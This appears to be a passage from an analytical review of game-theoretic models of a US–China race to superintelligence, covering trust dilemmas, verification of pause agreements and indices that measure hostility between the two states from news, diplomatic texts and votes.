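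If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which rises with the capability gap, Δ. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1 and the states are equal, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The model uses the same 0.15 for the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, although the two may not be equal in reality.

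The preprint describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations one state always wins, and σ only determines how much luck affects which one. σ is the inverse of what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. As in their model, states are more cautious when luck matters more.

Two states in this model can face four situations. Both may race, or both may pause. They may face a trust problem, in which each pauses if it expects the other to. Or the leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because it thinks speed is its only chance. When σ is 0.1, the preprint's formulas give the following ranges of C for each situation.

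| Gap Δ | Winner's advantage W | Both race | Trust problem | Only the follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0 | 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | below 0.6 | never | 0.6 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

Two equal states that put the cost of a catastrophe (C) at 1.2 times the value of a safe win will race if W is 1. If W falls to 0.7, they face a trust problem, and diplomacy could work. Raising C has a similar effect. With W at 1, the states face a trust problem rather than a race once C passes 1.6, and they pause without needing any trust once it passes 8.9.

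With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both states make the same choice. If W is 1 and C is 3, the leader pauses and the follower races even though it knows that the leader is pausing. Reassurance from the leader wouldn't help, because there is no trust problem to solve: the follower isn't racing out of fear that the leader will race. If W fell to 0.7, the follower would pause too. As in the race with public information, the follower's view of second place matters most when one state is well ahead.

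W is hard to measure because, like enmity, it combines hostility with the size of the prize. In the preprint, it covers hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser and the speed at which winning brings military power. W might fall from 1 to 0.7 because Washington and Beijing had become friendlier, or because officials had stopped believing that superintelligence would win wars. An index of diplomatic relations could detect only the first change. W could also stay the same if relations improved while officials came to expect more military power from superintelligence. The first-mover advantage A − B in the RAND model has the same ambiguity.

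A safe loss worth 1 − W looks just like the 1 − e that Armstrong and colleagues give to a team whose rival succeeds safely. But they value a disaster at 0, and here it is worth −C, so W and enmity are equal only when C is 0. Putting both models on the same scale gives

e = W/(1 + C).

A state with a W of 1 and a C of 4 therefore has an enmity of only 0.2. W and C affect the states' choices only through enmity, so letting C exceed 1 adds nothing that a low enmity could not already represent. This makes an analyst's work easier, because asking officials directly about enmity would capture W and C together. When the states are equal and σ is 0.1, both race if enmity is above about 0.39 and both pause if it is below about 0.10. Between those values, they face a trust problem.

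The preprint argues that perceptions of C are rising. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, polls showing public concern, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This evidence shows concern, but not how officials compare a catastrophe with losing to a rival, which is what matters in the model. The examples of government action also date from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues, writing in 2026, quote the Trump administration's intention to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven that presents the preprint's argument, accepts that whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today is a separate question.

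### Whether a decisive advantage is a reason to race or to stop

In the models discussed so far, the modeller chooses the value of winning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if winning is worth as much as supporters of an American race believe, states are in a trust dilemma. They start from two of those supporters' premises and try to show that these are reasons not to race.

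The first premise is that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the state that builds it first. For this to be true, military capability must jump too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and the new system must be able to overcome nuclear deterrents. The second premise is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival.

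Katzke and Futerman think that under these premises a race risks war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories first, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles. Good security may increase this danger, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the technology has fewer options besides force. A rival that did not understand the stakes would have no such reason to attack, but it would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race either.

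They also think that the premises make loss of control worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army would threaten the state that built it if it escaped control, and progress fast enough to produce a decisive lead would leave little time to develop safeguards. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower everyone else in their country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

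Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which it builds superintelligence alone. This preference makes the game a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. They infer that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be sufficient.

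The 11 percent depends on assigning a value of only 2 to racing while the other state holds back. If that value were 9, each state would need to be 50 percent sure that the other would hold back, and above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as a catastrophe whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore goes ahead, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence. Adding the risks of war and of tyranny at home would lower this threshold, but nobody knows by how much.

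The example also assumes an enmity of 1. If a Chinese system had the same 10 percent risk of escaping control, the United States would not race if it regarded Chinese dominance as less than about 44 percent as bad as a catastrophe. So even on Katzke and Futerman's premises, whether a state races can depend on how hostile it is to its rival.

Even a race with these serious dangers can be a prisoner's dilemma if a state expects to gain more by racing alone than it would lose to the dangers. The premise that states want only survival makes this less likely, because such a state would gain little from dominating others. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would value racing alone more highly. Officials who expected to control the system might also see the concentration of power as a benefit, even if it harmed their fellow citizens.

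The danger of preventive war may also be overstated. Rendall and colleagues think that officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, and find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They add that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Officials who dismiss superintelligence also have less reason to sign a treaty about it.

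The case for modelling the race as a prisoner's dilemma rests on the same belief in a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* presents its opponents' view as a table of payoffs, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Supporters of racing think a state with sole control of AGI could dominate the others, so the lone racer does best and the state left behind does worst. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers need advanced systems to learn how to control them.

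After setting out the dangers of a race, *Against racing to AGI* lowers the value of joint racing from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse for everyone but leaves the order of the payoffs unchanged, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a trust dilemma only if the value of racing alone drops from 4 to below 3. Lowering that value seems natural, because a state that races can lose control of its AI even if no other state is racing. The two sides disagree mainly about how far to lower it.

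*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether coming first would bring dominance. AI progress may be gradual, in which case a state would need a very long lead, not just the first system past some threshold. Military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture. The trailing state can also steal the leader's model, train its own on the leader's outputs, or sabotage data centres. These points do not rule out a decisive advantage, because a small lead could grow quickly if AI begins to speed up AI research.

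In the RAND model, doubts of this kind reduce A − B and make a trust dilemma more likely. They also weaken Katzke and Futerman's argument, because a prize that does not threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent is not worth a preventive war, so c falls as well. If A − B and c both halved, the game would not change. On balance, the doubts probably still favour restraint, because AI could escape human control without giving one state dominance over another. An analyst who lowers the estimated first-mover advantage should therefore re-estimate the danger too.

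### An agreement under which nobody wins

In the RAND model and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one state wins even if both hold back. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips that could prove how their owners use them, consider an agreement that would keep the balance of power as it is. They give keeping this agreement a value of 1 and winning a race a value of V. If one state secretly breaks the agreement, a race follows. It ends in catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise the cheat wins with probability w. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement is stable if

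V(1 − d)w < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a V of 1.5 and a d of 10 percent. With these values, a state would cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74 percent. They think quick detection could keep that chance well below 74 percent, since a state caught cheating at once would have little better than even odds.

The result is sensitive to V, as they point out. A state content with its present position would have a V near 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might have a V between 2 and 10. At a V of 4, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 50 percent to deter a state with even odds of winning. V is another way to put a number on rivalry, but it measures ambition, which a state can have without resenting its rival. A news index that recorded hostile statements could therefore miss an ambitious government that spoke politely.

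The capability gap affects whether the leading state would sign. If V is 1.5 and d is 10 percent, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse. It would sign if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17 percent, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement more valuable to the leading state.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model simplifies a good deal. It treats cheating as all or nothing, whereas a real state might refuse one inspection or do a little secret research. It also implies that above a certain risk of catastrophe, a state would not cheat however likely it was to win. They call this result unrealistic, because a state sure of a large lead could use part of it to make its AI safer. The paper gives this risk level as 1/V, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/V, which is 33 percent when V is 1.5, not 67 percent.

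They also doubt that states would consider defeat by a rival as bad as a catastrophe, and note that a milder defeat would make cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.5, a state would cheat once its chance of winning passed 61 percent, rather than 74 percent. In this model, hostility can help sustain an agreement, because a state that fears defeat will avoid starting a race it might lose. In the RAND model, the same fear breaks agreements, because the slower state can still lose even if both comply. The effect of hostility on coordination therefore depends partly on what the agreement does. Hostility makes cheating more attractive if the agreement only slows the race, but may make it less attractive if the agreement stops anyone from winning, provided that hostility does not also increase the states' desire to dominate each other.

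## A calibrated simulation of how long an agreement between rivals can last

Detecting a breach protects an agreement only if the other state still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, measures this *response window* in months. The window runs from a rival's secret breach until the breach becomes decisive. Gan finds that it shrinks during a pause even if both states comply, so an agreement can fail without either side breaking it.

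Gan takes his example from *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They stop improving AI in 2035, when it matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its chips, inspectors count them and audit data centres, and AI research is open to view. Gan asks whether such a deal could last, but his pause lasts three years instead of five and begins earlier, when AI can automate machine learning engineering.

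### How the follower catches up

Gan measures capability on a scale where 0 is an AI that automates machine learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0. The follower starts six months behind, at about −0.058. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower's progress per month is

dF_B/dt = a e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B).

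The first term is the follower's progress from its own research. The constant a, about 0.0016, is how fast the follower would progress at the start if its capability were already 0. The factor e^(γt) is the effect of acquiring more chips, which doubles the speed of research every year. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) is how much better AI helps researchers, and it rises tenfold as F_B goes from 0 to 1.

The second term is *diffusion*, the progress the follower gets from the leader's work, for example by using its algorithms or training on its models' outputs. Diffusion closes a fraction δ (about 10.6 percent) of the gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

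At the start, the follower's own research adds about 0.0014 a month and diffusion adds 0.0062, or 81 percent of the total. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and has to rely on its own slow research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Gan calculates the 81 percent diffusion share from two estimates by the AI Futures Project, a lead of roughly six months and a catch-up time of about a year. Nobody has measured the share itself. In a simpler version of the calculation, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the same catch-up time would imply a share of 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

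### From catch-up time to the end of the agreement

During the pause, both states stop improving their AI and continue safety research, so the capability gap stays the same. But they keep acquiring chips, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a state that breaks the agreement later has more computing power to use. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. If inspectors need ten months to find a secret programme, they would find one started on the first day before the follower overtakes the leader, but would find one started a year into the pause too late.

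The response window is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. To find how much monitoring a given window requires, Gan gives each state a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival cheats. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so they catch it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other state then restarts, and the cheat gets only 1. Cheating does not pay if

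3.2 e^(−mw) + 1 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each state 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window that satisfies both conditions is

0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's window reaches this critical length in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth. The capability gap is the same in month 19 as on the first day, so an analyst who tracked only test scores would get no warning.

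| Change to the example | Critical window (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

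Month 31.8 is where the calculation ends. From then on, the 36-month pause would be over before a cheat could catch up.

Matched safety research helps because it makes compliance more valuable. Gan assumes that without it, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. With a 36-month pause in his simulation, matching the leader's research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a 32 percent reduction. He then applies the same percentage reduction to a different figure, the 10 percent risk he assumes governments expect under an agreement. The additional 6.6 months therefore indicate the rough size of the effect, as he says, but are not an estimate.

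In this model, an agreement can also deter cheating that would probably succeed. At the start, a 32 percent chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable, so a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Most defence ministries would want better odds of detection, but even if both states spent their whole gain from the agreement on monitoring, their chance of catching a breach in time would be only 49 percent. Two governments that insisted on 90 percent would therefore never sign. As in a trust dilemma, both states may also race even when the agreement could hold, because neither wants to comply alone.

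Gan assumes the leader restarts as soon as inspectors report a breach, and the table shows how much a two-month delay would matter. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing power but contains no procedures for deciding what to do. Officials could easily spend two months arguing about whether a suspicious data centre was a breach.

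Limiting the number of chips would address the cause of the shrinking window. In the follower's equation, if neither side's computing power grew, γ would be zero and the window would stay the same length. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) warns that computing power left unused during an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended, and gives this as the reason Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

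Overtaking a paused leader may also not be decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader's research is much faster, so the leader still reaches a capability of 1 first, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that his payoffs make sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state can use it before either side finishes. If the whole first-mover advantage went to the state that finished first, this follower would gain nothing by cheating.

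### Rivals that are more alike

At the start of the pause, a follower with as much computing power as the leader, six months behind and copying nothing, would need 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and no agreement could hold. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin, but Gan's formulas imply that it would last only about five months. At the original cost, an agreement would be possible only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead.

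When two states have equal capability, neither has a lead to protect it, so any secret progress puts the cheat ahead. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can hold, but if it takes 12 months, an agreement can hold until month 12.4.

A larger American lead would not necessarily make an agreement last longer, because a leader that is further ahead also expects to do better in a race, and its rival expects to do worse. In the main example, each state expects to get half of the control that a race would bring. If the leader instead expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from the agreement, which would end in month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would end in month 2.9. Gan varies the lead and the shares separately, so his results do not show which effect would be stronger.

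Policies that slow the follower lengthen its catch-up time modestly. Halving the rate of diffusion, which represents better security around algorithms, lengthens it from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which represents chip restrictions, lengthens it to 13.3 months. Neither calculation includes any resentment that the restrictions might cause.

### Where hostility enters the calculation

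The model has no term for enmity. Gan builds the four payoffs from the value of surviving, Y, the additional value of strategic control, Z, and the share of control that a state expects if both race, χ:

- Both comply: (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- The state cheats and gets away with it: (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- Both race: (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- The state waits while its rival cheats: (1 − p₁)Y − d

The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither state advances (p₀), 20 percent if one does (p₁) and 40 percent if both do (p₂). Developing AI costs 0.8 (c) and pausing costs 0.2 (d). Y is 1, Z is 4 and χ is one half.

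Hostility can affect the result mainly through Z, because a state that fears its rival will care more about which of them has control. Like W in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Z also depends on the size of the prize. Gan varies χ but keeps Z at 4 for both states. He says no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z.

His values nevertheless imply an enmity of 0.8 on the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use. Before costs, sole control is worth 5 to a state that survives, a rival's sole control is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If sole control stays at 5 and only enmity changes, his formulas give the following results.

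| Enmity | Critical window (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 | About 30 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | About 9 |
| 1 | 12.3 | Never |

The dates for enmity values of 0.7 and 0.9 are interpolated between the paper's catch-up times. Changing enmity by 0.1 in either direction changes how long the agreement lasts by about ten months, so the result is at least as sensitive to enmity as to most of the inputs that the paper does vary.

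Less enmity does not always help in this model. When enmity is below about 0.49, neither state gains by cheating and the agreement needs no monitoring. Between 0.49 and 0.64, cheating pays off, but a state that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible and better inspections would not deter cheating. This range probably exists only because the model leaves out responses milder than racing, such as sanctions or expelling the rival's engineers.

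The danger that governments expect has a similar effect. The 10, 20 and 40 percent are assumptions about how governments see the risks, and they are milder than the simulation's own figures of 2.3 percent for a full pause and 80 percent for a race. With the simulation's figures, restarting is so dangerous that the threat to do it becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If full-speed development had a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat would be credible from the start, but the agreement would be worth so little that it could hold for only 0.1 months. The result of month 18.9 therefore depends on governments expecting a level of danger between these two.

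### Inputs from judgement

No input to the simulation is a measurement of American or Chinese AI.

| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Measured data | None |
| Judgements by the AI Futures Project | 18 months from the start of the scale to the end at full speed; a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed; 40 percent under strict regulation; a lead of about six months; a catch-up time of about 12 months |
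| Assumptions by Gan | The growth of computing power and its effect on research; the follower's slower safety research; all national payoffs and the risks in them; the cost of monitoring; a fixed window of 12 months for catching a breach by the leader |
| Values calculated to fit the others | The speed of the follower's own research; the rate of diffusion; the benefit of safety research |

The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of controlling AI, and offers the figures of 18 months, 75 percent and 40 percent "for the sake of example". It puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 40 percent figure applies to a regime in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan uses it for a 12-month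 pause, which is his own assumption.

The 75 and 40 percent figures do not affect the date, month 18.9, because the risks in the states' payoffs are chosen separately. Doubling the 18 months to 36 moves the date only to month 19.1. The date depends much more on the lead, the catch-up time and the payoffs, and researchers can at least try to measure the first two.

The two percentages affect how much risk a pause removes, but it depends more on whether the first state to reach the end of the scale ends the danger from both states' AI. The main version assumes that it does, for example by using its system defensively. A 24-month pause by both states then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the follower's AI instead remains dangerous until the follower also reaches the end, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 79 percent.

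Gan lists further limits. The game covers a single round of decisions, with no renewal or renegotiation, though he thinks repeated renewals could make an agreement easier to sustain. A state that starts cheating cannot stop. Inspectors never raise false alarms, which he thinks could make an agreement harder to sustain if they did occur. Computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the states agree. The model includes the money and staff needed for monitoring but not the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which is one explanation for why arms control is rare.

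He also discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped with the derivations, programming and editing, and that he checked all the output and takes responsibility for it. A reader can verify the critical window and the 81 percent by hand from the published formulas, but the later catch-up times require solving the follower's equation numerically.

### How much racing needs no rival state

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper by the same author, models three companies, rather than states, competing for a commercial prize. It uses the same capability scale and the same 75 percent risk at full speed. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each weighs only the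 danger to itself.

If each of the three companies puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety and they race, each puts 50 percent into capability research. They reach the end of the scale in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule set at the best pace for the three together would cut capability research to 0.06 percent, lengthen the time to 69 months and lower the risk to 5.8 percent. If each company puts 25 percent into safety, the risk is 53.6 percent when they race and 4.1 percent under a common rule.

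In this model, commercial competition can therefore account for a difference of 69 percentage points without any hostility between governments. This is not evidence that it does so in reality, because Gan took the 75 percent and the 50 percent as targets and adjusted the value of a head start until the companies raced that hard. When he lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent, the difference between racing and a common rule shrinks to 21 points.

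A voluntary agreement on safety controls would not remove this pressure. On 29 September 2026, the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but it has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Gan calculates that if audits led every company to raise safety spending from 5 to 25 percent, each would also raise capability research spending from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. He does not model how well the controls would work.

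Both papers use the same model of progress and danger, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much risk a rival state adds. When everyone develops AI at full speed, a foreign follower raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 80 percent. The follower matters much more when the leading country tries to slow down. The common rule lowers the risk to about 6 percent when there is no foreign rival, but a leader that slowed that much with a rival would lose its lead after about 13.6 months. The best constant pace that keeps the lead, with the same spending on safety, leaves a risk of 57 percent, of which 33 points come from the follower's own AI. A 12-month pause in which the leader works on safety leaves a risk of 29 percent.

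These figures again assume that the first state to finish ends the danger from both. They also measure the effect of a racing follower rather than of hostility, because Gan makes the follower race regardless of how the two states get on. But they suggest that the main effect of rivalry is to make restraint less useful, which an analyst who compared only full-speed races would miss.

Some remedies for commercial racing could weaken an agreement between states. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But foreign rivals could also read the discoveries, which would raise the rate of diffusion in the follower's equation and shorten the response window.

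## Measuring hostility from news, diplomatic texts and votes

In Gan's simulation, a change of 0.1 in enmity moves the end of an agreement by about ten months, but he had no measurement of American or Chinese enmity to use. Economists and political scientists have measured hostility between states for other purposes, mostly to learn how it affects trade and investment. They use news reports, officials' statements, governments' actions toward one another and their votes. An analyst of AI risk could borrow their indices but would have to choose carefully, because two of them, one for the world and one for the United States and China, are almost uncorrelated.

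### Counting words in newspapers

The standard index in economics is the Geopolitical Risk (GPR) index. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) builds it by counting newspaper articles in which a word such as "war" or "hostilities" appears close to one such as "threat" or "danger". The count excludes articles containing words like "movie" or "obituary" and is divided by the total number of articles. The main series uses ten newspapers and starts in 1985, while a longer one uses three and goes back to 1900. There are also indices for 44 countries, but the one for China rises with any dispute that involves China, including one with India.

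Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024), in *U.S.-China Tension*, built an index of tension between the United States and China. Each month they search seven large American newspapers for articles that contain at least one term from each of three lists: names for the two countries, subjects on which they disagree, and words that suggest tension. To choose the terms, they drew a random sample of about 4,000 articles that mention both countries, and six research assistants at the Federal Reserve picked out the 900 or so that discussed rising tension. Rogers and colleagues then used algorithms that group words by topic to identify the terms typical of those articles, and left out some, such as "virus", that would have brought in irrelevant articles.

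For each newspaper, they divide the number of matching articles each month by the total number of articles, then divide that share by its standard deviation so that newspapers whose coverage swings widely don't dominate. They add up the results for the seven newspapers and scale the total to average 100 over the whole period. A reading of 200 therefore means that there was roughly twice the usual coverage of US–China tension, which doesn't imply that the two governments were twice as hostile.

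Their series runs from January 1993 to September 2023. It jumped when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during the standoff over an American spy plane in 2001, and when the United States raised tariffs in May and June 2019. It peaked in March 2020, when the US administration was blaming China for the coronavirus, and was consistently above its average from 2015. An earlier version by Rogers, Sun and Webster (2021), in *US–China Tensions*, used ten newspapers and also peaked in March 2020, so the choice of newspapers seems to matter little.

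The GPR index captures almost none of this history. Its correlation with the tension index is 0.005, and they share only one spike, in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the GPR index was very high and the tension index was low. Someone who used the GPR index to measure US–China rivalry would conclude that it was intense in those months, even though American newspapers were paying little attention to disputes with China.

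The tension index could also have risen just because newspapers write more about China as its economy grows. To test this, Rogers and colleagues divided the count by the number of articles that mention China instead of by all articles. The new series still trended strongly upward and had a correlation of 0.86 with the original. They also applied the method to other countries and found that American tension with Japan declined over the period and tension with Canada had no trend, so the method does not produce a rise for every country.

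A bigger limitation is that all seven newspapers are American, while the game models also require a measure of the enmity of the follower, China. *Geopolitical risk* (Alonso-Alvarez, Bukina and colleagues, 2026), a database from Spain's central bank, covers the national press of 34 countries, using search terms in 15 languages. It measures how much each country's newspapers wrote about threats from Russia, China, the Middle East and North Africa, and the West. This is closer to what the models require, but Chinese newspapers print what the Communist Party permits, so a hostility index built from them would partly measure what the party wanted readers to think.

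### Four checks on the tension index

Rogers and colleagues compared their index with four other kinds of evidence. The first was a set of 318,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors. They searched these for tension words within ten words of "China", "Chinese" or "Beijing". The share of calls with a match had a high correlation (0.735) with the newspaper index from 2008 to 2023. The calls are not fully independent evidence, because both series use the same list of tension words and executives read newspapers.

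As a second check, Rogers and colleagues calculated, for each year, the percentage of United Nations votes in which the United States and China chose differently, counting an abstention by only one of them as a difference. The correlation with the newspaper index was 0.70. This is a better test because votes don't depend on what journalists find interesting. But there are only 30 annual observations, and both series rose after 2015, which would produce some correlation even if they were unrelated.

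The third check used American companies' investment between 1993 and 2019. When the index rose by one standard deviation, their investment in the following quarter was lower by 13.9 percent of its average level, after allowing for economic growth, general policy uncertainty and the GPR index. The fall was larger among companies more exposed to China.

For the fourth, Rogers and colleagues sorted stocks by how they had reacted to tension in the past. Stocks that did worst when tension rose went on to earn 1.39 percent a month above a safe asset, while those that did best earned 1.01 percent. This is consistent with investors wanting compensation for holding stocks that tension could hurt. The result is weaker than the one for investment. In the data from before 2018, the difference is 0.30 percentage points instead of 0.38 and is not statistically significant.

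These checks are good evidence that the index measures something that matters to business, but weaker evidence that it measures enmity. A company may postpone a factory because it doesn't know whether there will be a tariff next year, but would go ahead if it knew there would be one. Rogers and colleagues found this pattern when they separated tension words that suggest new barriers, such as "sanction" and "blacklist", from those that suggest uncertainty, such as "risk" and "accuse". Investment fell more in response to the uncertainty words. They conclude that a relationship that stayed bad but became predictable might do only limited economic harm. In the race models, by contrast, enmity makes states less careful even if it never changes.

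Evidence on politicians is closer to what an AI analyst needs. Rogers and colleagues read 2,067 bills in Congress that mentioned China or a related term, and judged whether a vote for each would fit with rising tension. Such bills, as a share of all bills, correlated with the newspaper index at 0.62 from 2000 and 0.82 from 2009. However, a bill commits its sponsor to little, and many never become law.

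### Articles scored by a language model

A keyword search can't tell a war from "the war on inflation". Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, gave the task to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They began with the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Chicago Tribune* from 1960 to 2025, and used a broad keyword filter to reduce 8.5 million articles to 4.6 million. The model then read the headline and first 2,000 characters of each and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The instructions reserve 0.2 to 0.4 for minor tensions and diplomatic disputes with little risk of escalation, and 0.8 to 1 for coverage of an imminent or new war, a major escalation or a comparable threat. The index for a day is

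(sum of the scores) / (all articles published that day),

scaled to average 100 between 1985 and 2019.

Iacoviello and Tong scored 1,050 articles themselves, and their scores had a 0.81 correlation with the model's. They judged that 13 percent of the articles in which the model found some geopolitical risk contained none, compared with a reported 21 percent for the keyword method. When the model was run again, 98 percent of the articles received the same score, and larger OpenAI models gave similar scores. The new index has a 0.69 correlation with a keyword index built from the same newspapers.

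The audit shows that the model applies the definition much as its designers do. It doesn't test whether the definition, which includes terrorism, captures hostility between states. Iacoviello and Tong acknowledge that their method is less transparent than a keyword list, because nobody can see exactly why an article received 0.4 and not 0.2. Hindsight may also affect the scores. A model trained on accounts of how the Cuban Missile Crisis ended might score an article from the second day of the crisis differently from a reader in 1962. A human audit today can't detect this, because the auditors also know how the crisis ended.

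The method can also produce an index for a pair of countries. For each article that scores above 0.5, the model names up to five countries and labels each as the initiator of a hostile act, its target, or a bystander harmed by it. If it is unclear who started a conflict, both sides count as initiators. The index for China acting on the United States is the share of a month's articles in which China is the initiator and the United States is the target. A separate index covers the other direction. The pair series on the project's website, *The AI-GPR Index*, run to March 2026.

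By this measure, hostility between the United States and China is mild. In the charts that Iacoviello and Tong presented in March 2026, the scale for the two countries ends at 10, compared with 15 for India and Pakistan and 100 for Russia and Ukraine. The cut-off of 0.5 probably explains much of this, because an article about a tariff or a ban on chip sales describes a dispute with little risk of war. It should score below the cut-off, so the model would never be prompted to identify the countries involved. A low reading therefore shows that newspapers reported little danger of fighting, but it is weak evidence about rivalry over technology.

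### What each side writes about the other

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), a preprint from August, used Google's Gemini model to classify more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025 by how they portrayed the other country. American language became lastingly adversarial in March 2018, and Chinese language in May 2019. During the 14 months between, an index based only on American texts would have shown a hostile relationship even though Chinese texts were not yet lastingly adversarial. If the follower's enmity determines how careful the leader can be, that index would have overstated the danger.

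The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, also looked for what predicted the change in Beijing. Confrontational American statements predicted later Chinese hostility to the United States, but Chinese statements about China's own strength, interests or national pride did not. This suggests that the United States could reduce Chinese hostility by changing how it talks, but the statements may not be the cause, because governments often make hostile statements while also taking hostile actions. In May 2019, for example, Washington was raising tariffs, and Beijing may have been reacting to those.

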